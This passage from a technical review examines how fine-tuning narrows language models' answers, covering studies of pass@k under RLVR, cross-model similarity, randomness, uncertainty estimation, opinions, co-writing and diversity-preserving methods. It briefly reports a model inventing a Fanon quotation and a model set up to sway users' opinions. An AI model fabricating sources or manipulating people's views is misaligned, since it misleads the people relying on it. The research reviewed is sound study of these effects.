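The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, but they were also about 11 times as long on the controversial questions and nearly 4 times as long on the others. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's five answers to a question also usually fell into the same category, so someone who measured only agreement between samples would conclude that it had lost a point of view.

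Lake and colleagues compared each chat answer with five base-model answers to the same open-ended question to find out whether useful content had disappeared. They used GPT-4 to rate how much of each base answer the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, so the chat model seemed to have dropped little of value.

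This test could miss a good idea in a bad answer. If a base model makes one original suggestion and then goes off topic, GPT-4 will probably rate the whole answer as unhelpful, and the suggestion won't count as lost variety. A better test would extract the suggestions from each answer, have people judge each one, and check whether the chat model ever makes the same suggestion.

Lake and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether the base model could still write the chat model's answers. They gave the base model similar questions with the chat model's answers, plus a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the closest of the base model's five attempts matched the chat model's answer about as well as the chat model's answers matched each other (0.33 against 0.34). The base model therefore still covered what the chat model did, but this does not show whether the chat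 model covered everything useful in the base model.

Presenting both sides is not always better, either. One of the controversial questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a balanced answer is no better than "no". A long answer can also list two views without indicating that nearly all experts hold one of them. Balanced answers also don't help a researcher who wants a model to imitate 1,000 survey respondents, because real respondents mostly pick a side.

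Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only small models and two sets of questions in English, and that their comparison would miss any viewpoint missing from the base model. Their design also doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. Their results do show that an assistant can become more uniform across samples while each answer becomes more inclusive. More recent work, such as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly trains for this inclusiveness.

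### Repeated attempts at hard problems

Variety is useful even for difficult mathematics and programming problems, which usually have a correct answer, because a model may need several different attempts to find it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began a dispute over how much of this variety survives reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The dispute therefore bears only indirectly on preference-based fine-tuning.

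Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR teaches models new ways to reason, as many people believed, by measuring pass@k as k increased. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained using RLVR without any SFT. The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RLVR version when both had 128 attempts.

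A made-up set of ten problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. RLVR raises this chance to 90% on eight problems and lowers it to almost zero on the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 4 | 34% | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 80% |

The model after RLVR is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model is more useful to someone who can run 64 attempts and check them with a program. Without such a program, the user would have 64 answers to each problem, about 58 of them wrong, and no easy way to find the right ones. Yue and colleagues therefore present pass@k as a test of what a model can do at all, not of how useful it is in practice.

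A model given enough attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems each model could solve, those where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. The base model and the RLVR model had each solved 25 such problems. At least one solution was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the RLVR model's. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain much of the base model's success on these problems, though the researchers could check only a small share of all the answers by hand.

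They also found that the base models already assigned reasonably high probability to the RLVR models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

How much is really lost depends on what happens to the low probabilities. If RLVR left a 0.1% chance of solving each of the two difficult problems in the made-up set, the model would have about a 63% chance of solving each one in 1,000 attempts. It would still have the ability, but would need many more attempts to use it. A curve that stops at 128 attempts cannot distinguish this from a complete loss.

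The claim that RLVR can't take a model beyond its starting point is more doubtful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if training follows a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. To see why this might work, suppose a problem needs two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone will rarely produce a success to reward. If easier problems first raise each step to 50%, the model will solve the full problem a quarter of the time.

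Yue and colleagues restricted their conclusion to the methods of the time, and suggested that larger training runs, better exploration and interaction over several turns might overcome the limit. The open models in their main experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so those results are weak evidence about the much larger systems developers have trained since.

Like RLVR, preference training can reinforce only answers that the model already produces. It could narrow the range of solutions further than RLVR does, because raters like familiar answers. The most direct evidence so far comes from Olmo 3, whose finished assistants had been through DPO and still solved about as many school mathematics problems in 16 attempts as the base model did. Those problems are easy for current models, so the result may not hold for hard ones.

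### Choosing a measure that fits the use

A result about lost variety is easier to interpret if we know how many of the model's answers a person will use and whether that person can recognise a good one.

| Use | Coverage that matters |
|---|---|
| A question of fact | None across samples. Each answer should be correct and should state its uncertainty. |
| Advice on a contested question | The main views within one answer, with an indication of how widely people hold them |
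| Imitating a population | The share of samples that express each view, compared with the real shares |
| Stories, names and other ideas | The number of different good answers in a batch of the size the user will read |
| A hard problem with a reliable checker | Pass@k at the number of attempts the user can afford |
| Making training data | The number of different valid outputs for a given cost |

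For the last of these uses, a small model may be the best choice. Shypula and colleagues found that models with about 500 million parameters often produced the most distinct valid programs per parameter, though larger models did better per attempt.

The number of users also matters. A person who asks for one bedtime story loses nothing if the model would tell everyone else the same one, but a magazine editor who receives a thousand submissions written with that model will notice the repetition, and people who write with it may start to sound alike.

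In the Olmo 3 results, DPO reduced variety on TruthfulQA, which could be harmless or even welcome if the model settled on true answers. The loss of variety in stories is harder to dismiss, because a writer who asks for 16 ideas wants them to differ, even if each one is better than the base model's.

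## What released models and their users show

Most people use only finished assistants, not the base models behind them. Researchers outside the companies have similarly limited access. They can sample a released model's answers freely, but they can't retrain it with one step left out. They can therefore measure how much variety reaches users, but usually can't tell which training stage or dataset reduced it.

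### Similar answers within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They chose 100 of these, such as requests for a motto or a product description, and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They sampled at temperature 1 and excluded only the least likely tokens. The paper concentrates on 25 of the models.

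The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's 50 answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of answer pairs were still above 0.8.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth. So a user who gives the same request to several assistants will probably get fewer independent ideas than the number of assistants suggests.

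For each request, the researchers also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 could come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answer, and they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap a good deal but still differ.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models. Similar preference data or pretraining on much the same web pages could have the same effect. The researchers could not test these explanations because companies keep most of their training details private.

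### How much similarity to expect

Answers to one request share a topic, so they will be more alike than answers to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a fairer baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They took the original answers from 43 of the models and compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

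These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers judged two ideas to be different. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs did, which is two to three times as high. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of models, but it suggests that the models do repeat ideas, though less than the first baseline implied.

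The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the imagery in 2,150 answers from the 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%.

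They conclude that the collection has one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. This gives less variety than two equal clusters would. Two answers drawn at random from the collection would both mention a river about 81% of the time.

Newer models still have this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a river in 80.5% of their metaphors for time. Across 12 topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. Time was one of the least varied topics, so the models' answers are generally more varied than the river figure suggests.

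The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. If most people would choose it too, the models may be reproducing human habits accurately. Neither paper has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the results.

Comparing assistants with people would show whether assistants are narrower, but measuring a loss from fine-tuning requires the base models, which the developers of the 15 newer models have not released. Some of the variety is still available in the finished models. When the prompt asked for less conventional metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35% with the most effective wordings, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

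### Whether reward models undervalue good alternatives

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scoring methods give equally good answers equal scores. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models for which the score was the probability the model assigned to the answer.

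The scores correlated less well with average human ratings when the researchers kept only answers of similar quality, or only answers on which people disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like about equally, which leads the trained model to overvalue one of them. This would matter a good deal because preference training with a small β can turn a slight difference in reward into a very large difference in probability.

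The correlations are only indirect evidence for this. They measure whether a reward model ranks answers in the same order as people do, and answers of nearly equal quality have almost no order to match. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2 points. Small differences between averages are then mostly noise, and even a perfect reward model would correlate poorly with them.

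A more direct test would measure how much reward scores vary among answers that people rate equally, then compare that spread with the score gap between good and bad answers. The ratio of the two limits how much coverage a developer can keep.

### Random numbers, games and poems

Base models are available for some open families, which allows a closer comparison. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four fine-tuned versions of each: Meta's own assistant and the Tülu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which adds RLVR.

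Each model first gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The fine-tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were much closer to an even spread. By a standard measure, the fine-tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models'.

Removing errors can't explain this fall in variety, because every number from 0 to 10 is an acceptable answer. A model that always outputs 7 is perfectly consistent by the definition used here, but it has lost nearly all its coverage.

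When the researchers asked for ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned models spread them more evenly, partly because they avoided repeats. Their most common result was ten different numbers, which a random process would produce only about once in 650 attempts. The base models most often repeated three numbers, as a random process does.

A predictable player loses at rock paper scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and always played the move that beat the most likely one. In a second game, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows the 70-billion-parameter models' wins minus losses, in percentage points.

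| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's assistant | −50 | −38 |

The base model did best in both games, and the same was true at 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The program exploits predictability more fully than a person would because it can read the model's probabilities, which an ordinary opponent can't. A person who played many rounds could still learn much of the pattern.

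Because the Tülu team released a model from each training stage, the table also provides some evidence about which stages caused the losses. In hide and seek, SFT caused most of the drop from the base model, and DPO added a large further drop.

West and Potts then had people judge four-line poems on four everyday topics. Each contest compared five poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, the full Tülu 3 model and Meta's assistant. Annotators judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks, so that one judgment would not influence another. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality, one for overall preference and none for pleasantness.

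If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests by chance about once in 81 attempts. For such a small test, that is fairly good evidence that the base model is more original. But each contest was decided by the best of five poems, and the base model's typical poem was unpopular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. The base model might therefore suit an editor who can choose among many drafts, but probably not someone who will read only one poem.

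The rankings also suggest how preference training could reduce originality. Poems that people found pleasant tended to be preferred (correlation 0.34), but originality had almost no relation to preference (−0.08). A reward model fitted to such choices would reward pleasantness and give almost no weight to originality.

### When repeated answers hide uncertainty

Many methods for detecting a model's errors depend on its answers varying. One method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. If ten samples give six different answers, the model is probably guessing, but if all ten agree, the method treats the model as certain.

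Using the entropy of sampled answers to detect errors works only if the model's answers vary more when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers each of 100 questions ten times, gives the same answer to a question every time, and gets 30 of the questions wrong. Every question has an entropy of zero, so the method cannot separate the 30 errors from the 70 correct answers. More samples won't help if they keep agreeing.

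In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens. Liu uses "alignment tax" to mean this loss of information about uncertainty, rather than the usual meaning, a loss of abilities. The main comparison was between the base and instruction-following versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Each version answered each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times at temperature 1.

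| Qwen3-14B | Average number of clusters in ten answers | Questions with a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.26 | 1% |
| Instruct | 3.58 | 28.5% |

The size of this difference depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, which measures wording more than meaning. "It is legal" and "It is illegal" overlap a lot, while two paraphrases of one fact may hardly overlap.

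Liu also grouped the instruct model's answers using models trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. Only 6–9% of the 200 questions then had a single cluster. This method may separate answers that agree on the main point but add different details. Embeddings, if anything, merged too many answers. On the full set of 790 questions, they put all ten answers in one cluster 79% of the time, compared with 40% for character overlap.

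In a check on another model, two embedding methods both found many questions with uniform answers, but the numbers of clusters they found for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). A developer who wants to know which questions have uniform answers would therefore get a different list from each method. This makes the finding more worrying than Liu suggests in treating it as two independent confirmations of the result.

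Answer length also affects how uniform the answers are. The main experiments stopped every answer after 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions where all the instruct model's answers fell into a single cluster from 32% to 8%, still above the base model's share, which stayed near zero. Part of this fall comes from the measure, because longer answers have more room for differences in wording.

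The effect also varies between models. With the original settings, all the answers to a question fell into a single cluster for 5.5% of questions with the assistant version of Llama 3.2 3B, but for only 1% with the assistant version of Mistral-7B. An instruction-following model can therefore keep nearly as many differently worded answers as a base model.

The Qwen comparison cannot show that preference training caused the difference, because the instruct model had gone through all of Qwen's fine-tuning. Liu blames DPO, based on tests that tracked two smaller models through each training stage. But in one of those tests, SFT reduced the average number of clusters as much as DPO did. The base model's nine clusters may also include many wrong answers, which a developer would want to remove.

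The practical result is clearer for uncertainty estimates. Liu scored each method by how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, where 50% is chance. On all 790 questions, entropy over clusters scored 55%. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 60% and needed only one answer per question. On the questions with a single cluster, entropy over clusters is always zero, so it scored exactly 50%, while next-token entropy still scored 60%.

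Token entropy therefore keeps some information that the samples have lost, but 60% is still poor. A small language model graded the answers as correct or incorrect, and its grades matched labels based on the reference answers only 77% of the time. This makes the five-point advantage less certain than the failure on single-cluster questions, which follows from the method's definition.

A developer can test for this problem by sampling ten answers to each question in a set and counting how often all ten agree. Agreement would be a good sign if the answers were nearly always right when they agreed. TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, so agreement is an unusually poor guide there. The problem may be smaller for ordinary questions.

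### Whose opinions remain

The opinions a model expresses can also become uniform. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used tools from public-opinion research to compare language models with human groups. They found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%.

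A model that approves in 99 of every 100 samples has kept the majority's view but lost the minority's. This is what we would expect if preference training amplifies majorities, but the approval figure alone doesn't establish that cause.

Text-davinci-003 is an old model, so its opinions are weak evidence about those of current assistants. Survey questions also make a model choose one option, when it might describe both sides if it could write freely, as Lake and colleagues found Llama 2 Chat tends to do. Among newer models, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to contested questions became more alike, but we can't tell from that similarity whose opinion remains.

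### Writing with a model

If many people write with the same assistant, their work may become more uniform too. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 native English speakers, hired online, who had experience of writing or editing. In each session, a writer wrote three argumentative essays of about 300 words on different topics, such as the most important things students learn at school.

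Writers worked alone on one essay, with OpenAI's base model davinci on another, and with text-davinci-003 on a third, in random order. When working with a model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject every suggestion. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten for each combination of topic and condition.

People used the two models about equally. They accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the time they requested one, and the models wrote about a third of the text. Padmakumar and He then had another language model summarise each essay as a list of key points, about seven on average, and measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped between essays on the same topic.

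| Measure | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with text-davinci-003 overlapped about 8% more than essays people wrote alone. This difference was statistically significant, but the smaller difference for davinci was not. The share of distinct key points depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. The table uses one of the four thresholds the researchers tried, and text-davinci-003 had the lowest share at all four.

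The effect is modest on average and varies considerably between topics. Essays written with text-davinci-003 had the highest median overlap on seven of the ten topics. The test for overlap treated the essays as independent, although the same people wrote several of them and each essay's score depends on the others. But a separate permutation test confirmed the fall in distinct key points.

The researchers recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers' own phrases and key points were about equally varied with both models. The extra similarity came mainly from the text that text-davinci-003 supplied. Its five suggestions at any moment also resembled each other more than davinci's did, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

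This is stronger evidence about users than a comparison of model outputs, because the writers could have rejected or edited the repetitive suggestions. They mostly left the repetition in, perhaps because none of them could see what the others were writing. Each suggestion may have improved one essay while making the collection less varied.

Padmakumar and He attribute the difference to training on human feedback, but the two models they compared, davinci and text-davinci-003, also differ in their base model, because text-davinci-003 descends from code-davinci-002. Since the conditions were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the choice of assistant affected the essays, but it can't separate the effects of the assistant's training stages.

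Current assistants can write a whole essay on request instead of a few words at a time. If people accept more of the text, an equally repetitive model would have a larger effect on what they publish. But a writer who asks for ten different arguments before starting might end up with a more original essay. Padmakumar and He did not test either of these uses.

Repeated use could also change the writers. Padmakumar and He cite experiments by Jakesch and colleagues in which a model set up to favour one side of a question influenced the opinions people expressed. They also warn that developers will train future models on text that people wrote with today's models. If that text is less varied, the next base model will have less coverage even before fine-tuning.

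## Tests of methods meant to keep both

PPO-ptx and weight averaging protect a model's abilities but were not designed to keep its answers varied. Several newer methods were, and they change the pretraining data, the fine-tuning objective, or only the way the model generates text. Methods that act earlier require more retraining, so researchers have generally tested them on smaller models.

### Annotations that carry variety over from pretraining

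In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should improve how a model writes without changing the range of subjects it writes about. Ordinary SFT changes both, because it trains the model to match everything about the example answers. If most of the example stories are about a girl in a cottage, the model learns to write about girls in cottages.

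They describe a model's answers y to a prompt x as

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where z is the content of an answer, such as its topic, characters and setting, and the sum runs over all possible contents. R is how often the model chooses each content, and Q is how it turns that content into text. The aim is to keep R from pretraining and take Q from fine-tuning. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

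1. Before pretraining, an existing language model labels every passage with short tags, such as "location: Paris". The tags go in front of the passage, and the new model learns to predict both.
2. For SFT, the labelling model tags each example answer in the same way. The new model receives the prompt, the tags and the answer, but its loss counts only the answer. Training therefore gives it almost no direct reason to change which tags it predicts.
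3. In use, the model first samples some tags and then writes an answer to fit them. The user sees only the answer.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters on 12 to 50 billion tokens, then applied SFT with about 939,000 examples from Tülu 3. They asked each model for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then gave one word each for a story's genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes. The table shows the average entropy of those words. Higher entropy means the words were more varied.

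| Model | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

At the largest model size, the method avoided about 85% of the loss that ordinary SFT caused, compared with 73% and 56% at the smaller sizes. The variety comes from the tags, since the same models did about as badly as ordinary SFT models when they skipped the tags.

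Adding tags only at the SFT stage raised the 1-billion-parameter model's score to just 7.06. Springer and colleagues conclude that the model has to learn the tags in pretraining. But this test also counted the tags in the loss, so it changed two things at once.

They also fine-tuned the largest models on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics a model wrote about followed the variety in its data, but with the new method it depended much less on that.

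The loss in ability looks small. On nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest model averaged 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary pretraining and SFT. But it scored lower on seven of the nine, and the averages are close mainly because it scored 8 points higher on BoolQ, a reading test. Without BoolQ, the averages are 61.8% and 63.1%. A small loss would make sense, because the tags replaced some ordinary text in pretraining.

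Labelling the corpus took about three days on a server with eight GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Springer and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the labels for models of any size. But larger models usually need more text. At the same rate, labelling Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take one such server about 300 days.

Springer and colleagues stopped at SFT, so their study doesn't show whether the variety would survive preference training. RLHF scores whole answers and could teach the model to choose whichever tags lead to high scores, unless developers also left the tags out of that loss. The researchers didn't test safety either, although the fine-tuning data included 100,000 safety examples.

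### Whether larger models lose more

Springer and colleagues also compared base models with the released assistants built on them, for Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). The variety of the stories increased with model size among base models but decreased among assistants. An earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, had already shown the decrease among assistants.

Their explanation is that a larger model can fit its fine-tuning data more closely, so if the example answers are narrow, its own answers become narrower too. Their SFT runs support this. Models that predicted the fine-tuning data better wrote less varied stories, and more SFT examples also reduced variety.

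The explanation is plausible, but the comparison of released models can't show that SFT alone is responsible, because the developers of both families also used preference training. In the table's SFT-only models, the loss didn't increase steadily with size (1.38, 1.83 and 1.68 points from smallest to largest), but the range of sizes is narrow, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Splitting the KL penalty

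Soft Preference Learning (SPL) acts on the preference objective itself. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and cross-entropy with the reference model, separate coefficients and maximise

expected reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the trained model's own answers. Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. The optimum is

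π(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z

If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the model gives that answer with probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). In the earlier 80/20 case, the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With α = 1, the exponent on p is 1, so the trained model gives the two answers 80% and 20% of the time, whereas the usual objective at β = 0.1 almost eliminates the minority's answer.

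The usual objective with β = 1 would give the same result here. The methods differ when the reference model favors one answer. Suppose the reference model gives the minority's answer 90% of the time. The usual objective at β = 1 then produces the majority's answer only 31% of the time, while SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 produces it 76% of the time, much closer to the raters' split.

This flattening makes bad answers more likely, because it weakens the effect of the reference model's low probabilities for them. In the earlier example, ten good answers have a probability of 7% each, and one of them has a slightly higher reward. If the remaining 30% is split among thirty bad answers at 1% each, then with α = 1 and β = 0.1, about 47% of the optimal model's output is bad, compared with 13% for the usual objective at β = 1. Real models can produce far more than thirty bad answers, so α can't safely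 be much larger than β unless the rewards separate good answers from bad ones very clearly.

SPL needs no separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that α multiplies the trained model's log-ratio between the preferred and rejected answers, and β multiplies the same log-ratio for the reference model. They call α/β a global temperature because raising it flattens the probabilities of whole answers without changing their ranking.

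For the chat test, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 16 answers were sampled for each of 500 prompts. Pairing each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality gave nine comparisons. SPL had a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine, and it beat every sampling method tested in six. In the other three, better sampling from an ordinary DPO model was competitive.

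**Repeated problem solving.** The mathematics test started from a Mistral-7B model after SFT. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each version solved at least once in the given number of attempts. The problems are grouped by how many attempts another model needed.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
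| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |

The gain is limited to hard problems with many attempts, where SPL with the lower α needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. With only one attempt at an easy problem, it was clearly worse than DPO. SPL is also sensitive to α, since a slightly higher value made it worse than DPO even on the hard problems. On the hard part of MATH, a more difficult set, however, the higher α did best, with 31.9% against 28.0% for DPO. Adding min-p sampling, which drops unlikely tokens, gave mixed results on hard problems.

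On the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model less well calibrated than it was after SFT, meaning its probabilities were a worse guide to whether it was right. SPL with a higher α/β improved calibration over SFT, with similar accuracy. This is probably the clearest case of SPL improving coverage without losing consistency, although choosing among four letters is a narrow test.

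Slocum and colleagues didn't measure how often the models refused harmful requests. One of their sample SPL answers, about class and nationality, supports its point with an apparently invented quotation from Frantz Fanon, including a page number. A measure of fluency would not detect this problem.

### Rewarding answers for being different

A developer can also reward variety directly, but an answer can be unusual because it is bad. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes a method called MoDA that pays for variety only when an answer is good enough. During training, the system prompt gives the model one of six numbered roles, in words as plain as "You are role 3". The model answers each request once in every role, and each answer earns:

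- A quality reward, based on a reward model's score.
- A diversity reward, equal to half the cosine distance to the most similar of the other five answers. An answer gets this only if its quality score passes a threshold.
- Penalties for excessive length, switching language or mentioning the role, all of which could raise measured variety without making the answers more useful.

For each prompt, the threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the original model, plus a fraction of the gap between their mean and highest scores. If the answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is a half, the threshold is 3.5, and four of the five pass. The gate therefore mainly excludes answers near the bottom of the original model's range.

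MoDA's quality score comes from a reward model, as in RLHF, so the method is preference-based training in the broad sense. After MoDA training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. On held-out open-ended requests, the embedding distance between answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best version of DivPO, an earlier method that trains on preference pairs chosen for both quality and variety. The average score on seven ability tests was about 10 points higher than that of the original Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off.

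The developer can leave out the role to get the model's standard behaviour, which is useful for questions with one right answer. However, the training reward and the main test of variety both use sentence embeddings, so part of the gain may be specific to that kind of measure. Training started from a finished assistant, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the base model's variety came back. None of the eleven benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

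*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DMPO, a related method for verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model samples a group of solutions, and a program scores them. DMPO turns the scores into target shares proportional to exp(reward/α), so solutions with equal scores get equal targets, however likely they were before. An extra loss term moves the model's relative weighting of the solutions towards these targets. This counteracts the usual tendency of common answers to receive the largest updates.

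On a set of hard optimisation problems, DMPO's solution quality reached 43.9% of a near-optimal baseline, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The score measures how good the solutions are, so it is indirect evidence about their variety. DMPO compares average log-probabilities per token, and two solutions can have the same average but very different total probabilities if one is much longer. Equal targets therefore don't guarantee that the model samples the solutions equally often. The method can also protect only solutions that appear in the sampled group.

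### Raising the temperature

Sampling temperature is easy to change, but janus's tests of text-davinci-002 showed that a high setting can turn answers into nonsense, because temperature acts on one token at a time. At temperature t, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1, regardless of whether the whole answer still makes sense.

Suppose that at each step one sensible token has 99.99% of the probability, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1, a 200-token answer has about a 2% chance of containing at least one nonsensical token. At 1.1 the chance is about 12%, and at 1.4 it is over 99%. After one such token, the model continues from damaged text, which makes further errors more likely.

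Slocum and colleagues' sample stories show the same effect. At the normal temperature, their DPO model named the doctor Amelia in both stories. At a temperature of 1.4, one story had a different name, but the other broke down into fragments of computer code. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), Peeperkorn and colleagues found that higher temperature is only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly related to incoherence. Methods such as min-p remove many nonsensical tokens, but they can't make a different idea the model's most likely choice.

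### Decoding with the base model

If the base model still has the variety, a developer can use it alongside the finished assistant. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both models. Ten answers from the Llama 3 base model with 8 billion parameters fell into about eight groups by meaning, with an average quality score of 1.28. Ten answers from the assistant fell into fewer than three groups, with a score of 7.62.

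BACo uses a base model and an assistant to write a single answer. In its best version, the assistant supplies punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model supplies the next token if its most likely choice has a probability below a threshold, since several continuations may then be reasonable. Otherwise, the assistant supplies it. The models can switch only between words. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text.

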